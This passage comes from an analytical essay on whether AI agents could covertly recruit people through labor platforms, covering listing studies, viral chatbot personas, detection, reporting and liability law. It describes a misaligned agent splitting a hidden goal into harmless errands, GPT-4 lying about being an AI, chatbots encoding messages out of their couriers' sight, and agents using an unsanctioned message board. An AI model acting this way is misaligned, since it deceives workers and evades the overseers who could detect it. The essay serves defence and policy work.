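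Later data describe the listings more fully, but not the work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings collected on May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no job left 779.

| | February 20, 2026 | May 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job listings | 303 | 779 |
| Poster labeled human | 300 | 676 |
| Poster labeled agent or bot | 0 | 72 |
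| Other labels | 3 | 31 |
| Already canceled | 50 (17%) | 404 (52%) |

The two studies collected listings differently, so the higher share of cancellations may not mean that more jobs fell through. The labels marking listings as posted by an agent, a bot or a human had also changed, but they were still unreliable. The 72 listings labeled agent or bot appeared under only 20 names, and half of those listings were under a single name. That name also appeared on 13 listings labeled human.

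YeckehZaare mainly studied how workers had to prove that they had finished. Clients wanted a photograph in 37 percent of the listings, proof of identity in 31 percent, and work, availability or evidence on several occasions in 19 percent. So an organizer that asked for a picture of the bandstand every evening would not stand out much on this site. Supposed agents asked for repeated work or checks in a share of their listings more than twice as large as humans did, but nearly all of those requests came from the one busy name. Without it, the agents' share was smaller than the humans'.

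Neither study could observe whether workers finished a job or got paid. In December 2026, RentAHuman's homepage advertised more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries but gave no number of completed jobs, and there seems to be no public count elsewhere. The lack of a published count is weak evidence that the number is small, since a company with impressive figures would have a good reason to publish them.

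Other marketplaces of this kind have attracted even less business. YeckehZaare found one listing on one competitor and none on another in May, and four across the two in August. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, cautions against generalizing from the early RentAHuman data until researchers have repeated the measurements on other platforms and at other times. At present, almost no other platform has enough listings to measure.

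### Chatbot personas that spread through their users

Some people have done things for an AI without being offered money. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) describes a pattern in hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Around April 2025, ChatGPT users began to announce that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being with its own name. They posted its manifestos and poems, and eventually the chatbot wrote nearly everything they posted. Many founded online communities for these texts.

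The texts had much in common, although their authors often didn't know one another. Their subjects included spirals, recursion, AI consciousness and rights for AIs. Users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer files meant to preserve a particular persona. A comment below the article, apparently by Lopez, mentions 115 recorded cases and includes a guess that the total is between 2,000 and the tens of thousands.

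At first sight this resembles the scenario, because an AI talks to many people separately and they all begin to spread its messages and build places for them. Some even carried messages between two chatbots by copying each reply into the other's window. In one such exchange the chatbots switched to an encoding that looks like random letters, so the two people passing on the messages presumably couldn't read them, although they could have decoded them with any free decoding tool. Until then, couriers who didn't know what their messages said had been only hypothetical. Lopez decoded the exchange and was glad to find a commitment to nonviolence.

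However, a simpler explanation than a coordinated effort is that all of these people were talking to much the same model. If GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT involved in most cases, tended to drift toward mystical talk in long conversations, thousands of users would get similar texts with no communication between the chats. Cases suddenly became common just after an update to the model in late March, which supports this explanation. Even a weak tendency could be enough, since ChatGPT had 190 million daily users by a figure that Lopez uses, and 2,000 cases would be about one user in 95,000. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found some of the same themes, including AI sentience and rituals, in the private conversations of separate users.

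Users also imitated one another. In the few conversations that Lopez could read in full, the user had often started with a seed prompt from someone else. Lopez tried several seeds on a newer model, and about half of them produced the same kind of persona. Shared prompts therefore explain some of the resemblance between distant users.

Copying can also make a text look purposeful when nobody has a plan. A persona that urges its user to post online will appear online more often than one that doesn't, just as a chain letter with instructions to copy it outlasts one without them. Anyone who later searches Reddit will therefore find mostly personas that encourage posting. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's article, uses this kind of selection to make a testable prediction that personas that get people to post a lot should do more harm than those that stay in a private relationship.

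A hub would give different people different tasks, and change one person's instructions when another failed. The users Lopez describes instead all did much the same things, and nothing suggests that anyone collected the results. The case is therefore closer to leaderless resistance than to the bandstand plan. Lopez also thinks the behavior most likely emerged mostly without a deliberate plan, but takes the possibility of deliberate action seriously.

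The users' most concrete achievement was getting GPT-4o back. OpenAI retired the model on August 7, 2025, many of its users protested, and the company restored it within days. Lopez wonders whether the model was merely lucky to have such defenders. But losing a companion is reason enough to protest, even without the companion's encouragement. The protesters also knew what they were asking for and wanted it themselves, so they were not unwitting in either sense.

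Many similar messages can also come from very few sources. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a chain letter on a forum for AI agents, which told each agent to post in a certain section, include the full text of the invitation and save the rule in its memory. Most of the many posts that followed came from seven accounts that posted at the same steady rate, and there was no evidence that the message kept spreading from agent to agent.

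In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to communicate with one another. This makes it more plausible that many instances of an AI could act as one organizer, but it is not evidence about whether they could recruit humans.

### How the observations fit the five requirements

| Requirement | GPT-4, 2023 | AI Village, 2025 and 2026 | RentAHuman listings, 2026 | Chatbot personas, 2025 |
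|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching people | One worker, through an account that researchers supplied | Yes, in the open | Yes, with many applicants per listing | Yes, but the users started the conversations |
| Getting them to act | Yes, for about $30 | 23 and 15 guests, with human help | Few places filled, completed work unknown | Yes, mostly posting online |
| Dividing a goal into tasks | The researchers' prompt chose the task | Yes, but everyone knew the goal | Perhaps, in the calls to a library | No sign of it |
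| Hiding the sponsor or purpose | The model denied being an AI | Not attempted | Unreliable labels, and some tasks with no stated purpose | No known hidden sponsor |
| Combining and correcting results | Needed a researcher's hint | Partly, with people on the spot | Designed, but not seen working | No sign of it |

AI agents can openly hire or recruit people for errands. GPT-4 did so with heavy assistance, and the AI Village agents found a host for their event with a single tweet. The 2025 agents' worst mistakes, such as hunting for an imaginary mailing list, are little evidence of what newer systems can do. The 2026 event suggests that planning and paperwork are no longer the hard part. The agents still depended on a person to sign, shop and tell them what was happening, and most of the people who had promised to come did not attend.

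None of these cases combined many hidden tasks into one covert goal. The AI Village came closest to combining tasks, since a host, a film crew and guests had to be in one place at the same time, but it hid nothing. The listings came closest to hiding a purpose, though nobody has shown that any of them belonged to a larger plan. Together, these cases don't show that the full scenario would work, because secrecy makes coordination harder. In 2026, for example, Schiavo could solve problems because she knew what the event was for.

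The agents in the AI Village and the GPT-4 test were also pursuing goals that people had given them or approved. AI Digest let the Village agents choose their own goal, but they settled on the event after staff suggested that writing a story was a little unambitious. So neither case tests whether an agent would recruit anyone against its user's wishes.

Both listing studies could also miss a project split into harmless-looking jobs, because coders judged each listing by what it said. Mehta and Deshkumar grouped listings by account and by similar titles, which works well for finding one client asking for the same thing many times. But if the bandstand organizer had posted its jobs on RentAHuman from twenty accounts, the coders would have read one listing about measuring railings, another about a tin of orange paint and a third about a photograph at sunset. They would have found nothing wrong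 with any of them and had no reason to connect them.

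## Detection and liability: tracing separate tasks to one source

Anyone who judges job listings one at a time will miss a plan that an organizer has split into harmless errands. But the errands may still be linked, for example by one account that paid for all of them or by the same clumsy sentence about sending a photograph in twelve listings. Such a link can turn exposure, the discovery of one task or recruit, into attribution, tracing it to whoever directs the plan. If police question a man carrying orange paint and nothing connects him to the organizer, they learn about his purchase but not who directed it.

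### What separate tasks have in common

Recruits who never meet may still get their money from one source. AML Intelligence describes a case in which Reuters traced bitcoin payments made to Pavan, a detainee in Poland who had been recruited by Russia's security service, the FSB. The payments came from two wallets, both funded by one large wallet. That wallet had processed over $600 million, so most of its transactions were probably unrelated to Pavan. The tracing found a shared source of funds but did not identify a person behind it.

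Reuters could start from transactions listed in court documents. Without a first payment to follow, investigators have much less evidence to work with. An expert quoted in RUSI's *In Ukraine, Contract Saboteurs Fuel Propaganda About a Pro-Moscow Resistance* (2026) describes loosely connected people, small payments (often in cryptocurrency) and "very little traceable structure".

An ordinary labor platform has better records. Workers saw the RentAHuman account that used three names as three clients, but the site attached the same account number to all of its listings. Such records are useful only while they exist, however. The Insider reports that journalists at the news outlet Vot Tak counted over 20 million disguised ads for sabotage in Telegram job chats in 2026, and that many of the accounts posting them disappeared within days.

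Repeated wording can connect accounts that share no payment details. Mehta and Deshkumar compared the titles of RentAHuman listings and found 55 groups of near-duplicates. A request to measure railings and a request to buy paint would have different titles, so an investigator would have to connect them by comparing the rest of the text, such as the instructions about proof and payment.

Similar wording is, by itself, weak evidence that separate tasks share a source. When OCCRP showed one recruiter's chat with an undercover reporter to officials from five security agencies, four said it closely resembled cases they had seen. They had recognized a recruiting method, which several recruiters might share.

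Investigators look for several overlaps at once. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) uses such overlaps to connect two groups of false accounts on X. Accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted it was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. An account in one group had also reposted text that ChatGPT wrote for the other. OpenAI was more cautious about a possible link to an older Chinese operation because it considered the evidence, which was shared images, insufficient to establish a connection.

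Even several overlaps can be coincidental when there are many accounts to compare. Suppose two unrelated listings have a 1 in 20 chance of matching on each of three independent signs, and so a 1 in 8,000 chance of matching on all three. But 303 listings form 45,753 pairs, so about six unrelated pairs would match on all three by chance.

### How companies find false accounts

Social media companies have the most practice with this kind of detection. Every covert influence network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had used generative AI, for tasks ranging from making profile pictures to automatically producing text and video. Meta still found the networks through their behavior, technical traces and the connections between accounts. One network posted the same text from different accounts in quick succession. Another renamed several dormant pages at the same moment, just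 before a campaign aimed at Hungary's election. Meta also found that two Russian operations had outsourced work to the same contractor.

The contractor is a useful precedent for the AI scenario. An organizer that uses intermediaries gains distance from its recruits, but each handoff gives investigators another place to look, and two operations that hire the same intermediary become easier to connect. Meta makes a similar point about online scams, in which one group creates accounts and another uses them.

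Companies also depend on tips from one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described how an investigation of AI-written social media posts led to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Meta removed 24 accounts and pages connected with the institute after OpenAI shared its information. Another investigation began with a tip from Google's analysts about part of a network's activity, according to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025).

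Sharing information matters because operators spread their work across companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and may involve more than one AI model. If one company's AI writes an organizer's messages and another company handles the payments, each may never see the other's records. In a joint operation against scam centers in May 2026, each participant acted on the part it could see. Meta removed accounts, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze over $3 million, and Thai police arrested 63 people.

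Meta concludes that behavioral detection still works against operations that use AI. The evidence comes from networks that Meta caught, so it can't show how many escaped. Its methods also mainly target false accounts. A person who takes a job measuring railings has a real name, a real account and a normal history, so the suspicious traces will be on the organizer's side.

Finding the false accounts may not reveal what the real people knew. A few people in Israel may have represented the Burke Institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia.

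There may also be no complaints from victims, which start many fraud investigations. Meta found networks of fake charities whose donors often never realized they had been cheated, so they had no reason to complain. A recruit who bought a tin of paint and received the promised forty dollars has even less reason to complain.

### Seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar tested whether simple screening could have caught abusive listings on RentAHuman. Two coders independently labeled all 303 listings, then discussed the 24 on which they disagreed. The researchers then wrote seven rules that search for warning signs, such as requests to open accounts in bulk or offers of many places at a very low price. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the coders had judged abusive.

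This test is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The researchers wrote the rules after labeling the abuse and tried them on the same listings, so they already knew what the rules had to find. They also reexamined two borderline listings that the rules had caught and counted both as abusive. If they had counted neither, there would have been three false alarms. The study's breakdown of abuse by type also adds up to only 35 listings, and the researchers don't account for the other 16. A fairer test would apply the same rules to listings from a later month.

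The low number of false alarms also depends on how common abuse was. One false alarm among about 250 legitimate listings is a rate of 0.4 percent. On a site with 100,000 listings, 10 of them abusive, the same rate would produce about 400 false alarms. Reviewers would have to clear about 40 honest clients for each abusive one, even if the rules caught all 10.

The rules catch crude listings, which were common on RentAHuman in its first weeks, but they are not meant to catch tasks that look harmless alone. The coders classified GroundAssist's calls to a library as reconnaissance, but those listings were unusual mainly because they included a web address for submitting the answers. A request for a tin of orange paint contains no warning sign, and a rule broad enough to flag it would also flag much of the ordinary shopping on the site.

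### What recruits can report

Recruits sometimes notice warning signs that a screening rule can't detect, such as a client who avoids a simple question. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, asks the public to report suspicious errands. The examples in its *'The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor'* include delivering an unknown parcel, photographing a building and buying certain materials from a construction store. Two of these three resemble jobs in the bandstand plan.

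Ukrainians can report recruitment attempts by calling one national number or writing to one chatbot. The chatbot had received over 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), and over 18,000 by February 2026, according to LB.ua (2026). Euromaidan Press credits it with helping to detain more than 600 people in 18 months, though that help could range from starting a case to confirming one. People elsewhere would probably report less, because the war keeps Ukrainians alert.

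An illustration, with numbers that are the author's own, shows why it matters where the reports go. Suppose an organizer has 500 recruits, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting something odd, independently of the others. The expected number of reports is 500 × 0.01 = 5, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

One report of an odd errand is unlikely to reveal a plan, because there is nothing to compare it with. If every report goes to the same office, the chance that it receives at least two is

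1 − 0.99^500 − 500 × 0.01 × 0.99^499 ≈ 96%

Now suppose there are 50 separate offices that share nothing, and each report is equally likely to go to any of them. An office can expect only 0.1 reports, and the chance that it receives no more than one is about 1.1 × e^(−0.1). The chance that at least one of the 50 offices receives two or more is therefore about

1 − (1.1 × e^(−0.1))^50 ≈ 21%

The recruits are equally observant and send the same number of reports whether those reports are split among 50 offices or pooled. Pooling raises the chance of having at least two reports in one place to compare from 21 to 96 percent. The 50 offices could be police stations, or labor platforms that don't share complaints with each other.

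The 99 percent chance of receiving at least one report depends on the assumption that recruits report independently. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the organizer's cover story is so good that nobody reports anything, and an even chance that it is poor and each recruit has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The expected number of reports is still five, but the chance of receiving any falls from 99 to 50 percent.

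Pooling reports also does little against a small plan. If each of the bandstand's 20 recruits has the original 1 percent chance of reporting, a single office collecting all the reports has an 18 percent chance of receiving at least one and less than a 2 percent chance of receiving two or more. Somebody would probably have to act on a single report to stop a plan of that size.

An office that has two related reports must still recognize them among all the others. The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026) reports that the FSB's own hotline received almost 147,000 calls in 2025, of which the agency considered almost 16,000, or about 11 percent, significant. Regional offices received over 97 percent of the significant calls. By these figures, about one in five regional calls was significant, compared with fewer than one in 100 calls to the national line.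 Perhaps people with specific information prefer a local number. A central office that receives so many insignificant calls could overlook two that are related. It could match reports more easily if each included the client's account name, the source of the payment and the exact text of the messages.

A well-known reporting channel also attracts imitators. UNN's *Burn" the FSB agent" effectively* warns of fake versions of the Ukrainian chatbot. Someone who reports a recruiter through one may be sending the information to the people the recruiter works for.

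### The innocent agent rule

After investigators have traced the recruits and the organizer, a court has to decide who is guilty. Criminal law has long had a rule for organizers who use unwitting people to commit a crime.

In September 1572, an Englishman named John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry another woman. His friend Alexander Archer advised poison and bought it, and Saunders gave it to his wife in a roasted apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their daughter Eleanor, who was about three. Saunders objected that apples were not good for small children, but he let Eleanor eat it because he feared suspicion. His wife recovered, but Eleanor died.

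The old law report reproduced in Crofts's *The Poisoned Apple of Malice* treats Saunders as guilty of murder and adds that "the wife, because ignorant, is not guilty". The wife, Eleanor's mother, handed over the poison without knowing what it was, much as a courier might deliver a dangerous parcel. Crofts dates the case to 1576 and the summary in *Rex v Saunders and Archer* dates it to 1573, but they agree on the result.

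The rule excuses the person who was deceived and treats the instigator as the perpetrator. *Innocent agency and causation* explains that the instigator cannot be an accessory, because the innocent agent has committed no crime to which anyone could be an accessory.

Australia's federal criminal code has a modern version of the innocent agency rule. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for lawyers, gives the example of someone who tricks another person into fetching goods that belong to a third. If the trickster acted dishonestly and meant to keep the goods, the trickster is guilty of theft despite never touching them. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person who fetched the goods was innocent. That could greatly help in cases like the killing of Kim Jong-nam, where the murder charges against the two women never reached a verdict.

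The Australian rule requires that the defendant intentionally brought about the other person's conduct and had the state of mind that the crime requires. A user who tells an AI agent to arrange a theft meets both conditions, even if the agent hires the people who carry it out. If no human wanted the crime, there may be no one who meets both conditions.

### When nobody wanted the crime

Krook illustrates this problem with an imagined pyramid scheme, which an agent sets up after a user tells it to make lots of money. The people it hires on Fiverr establish a company, set up its finances and organize meetings. The user never intended a crime, and the developer neither intended nor foresaw one. The agent can't be guilty because the law does not recognize it as a person or as having a guilty mind. The people it hired are guilty only if they knew enough about what they were doing. If they did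 not, nobody is liable for the crime, even though people have lost their money.

Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behavior their makers could not predict.

The gap is real, but a pyramid scheme is a poor example of it. Such a scheme pays early members with later members' money, and the people who run its meetings would have to explain the payments to newcomers, so some of them would soon understand the business. A user who came back, saw where the money was coming from and kept it would also have guilty knowledge from then on. The argument works better for a short plan that is finished before anyone discovers it. If a misaligned agent arranged for the bandstand to be orange by Sunday evening, neither its user nor the twenty recruits would have had a chance to learn the truth and carry on anyway.

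Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in one of the 20 outcomes, no liability in nine, and liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten. This count makes the liability gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI itself, which no court can find guilty under current law. A better measure of the gap is how often all four parties escape liability in the same case, which depends on what the user and the recruits knew.

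When the user is anonymous, the recruits may be the only people the police can identify. Krook notes that this gives law enforcement a strong incentive to find a way to hold the recruits responsible.

### How much should a recruit have to ask?

Krook writes that people who suspect a crime and adopt a "don't ask questions" approach might be guilty through willful ignorance, also called willful blindness. Recklessness is slightly different and means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. A courier who thinks a parcel may contain drugs and delivers it anyway is reckless, and one who also refuses an offer to look inside is willfully blind. The person who measured the railings is neither, because the job gave no cause for suspicion.

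Krook also expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care for people who work for AI agents. For example, if an agent asked someone to accept a huge transfer of money, that person would have to make inquiries first. This seems fair when the request is plainly strange, but it is less clear what inquiries a worker could make about a tin of paint, except to ask the client, who may lie.

Krook goes further by proposing strict liability for commonly known risks, which would let a court convict without proof of intent or carelessness. Applying this to recruits would put the heaviest burden on the people with the least information. In February 2026, RentAHuman labeled even listings posted through software as coming from humans, so a careful worker could not have relied on the label. Strict liability could also discourage reporting. A recruit who realizes that the council never ordered any painting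 should call the council, but would hesitate if calling meant confessing to a crime.

Krook discusses several other ways to close the gap, most of them aimed at users and developers:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the user like the keeper of a dangerous animal | A user who knew that an agent was dangerous would be liable for harm it did after escaping control | An agent may give no warning before its first crime |
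| Require human approval | A person would check the agent's decisions | Agents make too many decisions for a person to review |
| Make it a crime to bypass an AI's safeguards | Users who deliberately disable protections would be liable | It could catch researchers who test those protections |
| Judge a developer by its systems | Poor testing and a poor safety culture could count as the company's recklessness | It would require changes to civil and criminal law |
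| Make developers strictly liable for harm to society at large | They would be treated like chemical makers whose products leak | Developers have not found a way to prevent every misuse |
| Hold the AI itself responsible | The law would recognize agents as legal persons | A user could replace a punished agent by opening a new chat |

The objection to human approval is weaker when an agent hires people, because an agent may open a thousand web pages but rarely needs to hire that many people. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest requiring a person to approve listings above a certain level of risk, and having the software that connects agents to labor platforms enforce a similar check. If the user in Krook's example had needed to approve each job, the request for someone to run weekly investment meetings would have been hard to miss. Approval would not stop a user who wants the crime, but it would make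 their guilt easier to prove.

### Rules at the point of hiring

Criminal penalties come after the harm. Other rules could apply earlier, when an agent offers somebody a job, and some existing laws already do part of this.

The simplest safeguard is to tell workers that their client is an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement probably covers an agent that messages a worker, but it is less clear that it covers a job listing nobody has answered yet. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Hiring someone for an errand is arguably a purchase of services. Such laws address the sort of deception GPT-4 used when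 it lied to the TaskRabbit worker.

Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to go further and show workers whether each job came through the website or from software. This would be easy to do, since RentAHuman already records it. But workers would not learn from the label why an AI wants the railings measured, and on a site built for AI clients, the label would not surprise them.

Verifying clients' identities would help investigators more than it would help workers. Krook discusses a proposal to link every agent to a human with a unique identity, who would answer for what the agent does. Existing law has similar requirements, but they often apply to the worker instead of the client. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, makes online marketplaces collect identity details from traders who sell to consumers, and on a labor platform the seller is the worker. Laws against money laundering do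 require banks and payment companies to identify their customers, so a client who pays by card has usually shown identification to one of them. Verification gives the police a name to start with, although in a case like the pyramid scheme it would be the name of a user who did not know what the agent was doing.

Records kept by AI providers could show whether the user asked for the crime or the agent came up with it, and most of Krook's analysis depends on that fact. Krook cites The New York Times' lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for preserving chat logs, but that is a civil copyright case, and a court cannot make a company keep logs it has already deleted. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs from systems it classifies as high-risk, generally for at least six months. That category includes tools made for recruitment but may not include a general assistant that hires someone.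 Longer storage would also mean keeping the private conversations of millions of people who have hired nobody. A narrower rule could require providers to keep only records of each job an agent posts, the instructions that led to it and the payment, but even that rule would not cover an agent running on its operator's own computer.

A reporting channel for workers would cost little by comparison. The Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to let people report illegal content, but an advertisement seeking someone to buy orange paint is legal. The EU's Platform Work Directive may be more useful, although its purpose is to protect workers' rights. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to adopt it, and it requires labor platforms to give workers a way to contact one another privately. It is much harder to keep recruits unaware of a shared plan when they can compare their tasks.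 But the directive applies to platforms that use automated systems to organize work, so a simple listings board might fall outside it.

None of these laws requires platforms to pool reports about tasks that are merely odd. A shared channel would have to accept reports about legal errands. Most strange requests are innocent. For example, the agent that requested delivery of a cold drink in Barcelona may have been acting for a user who was just thirsty. The channel would therefore need to protect clients as well as workers.
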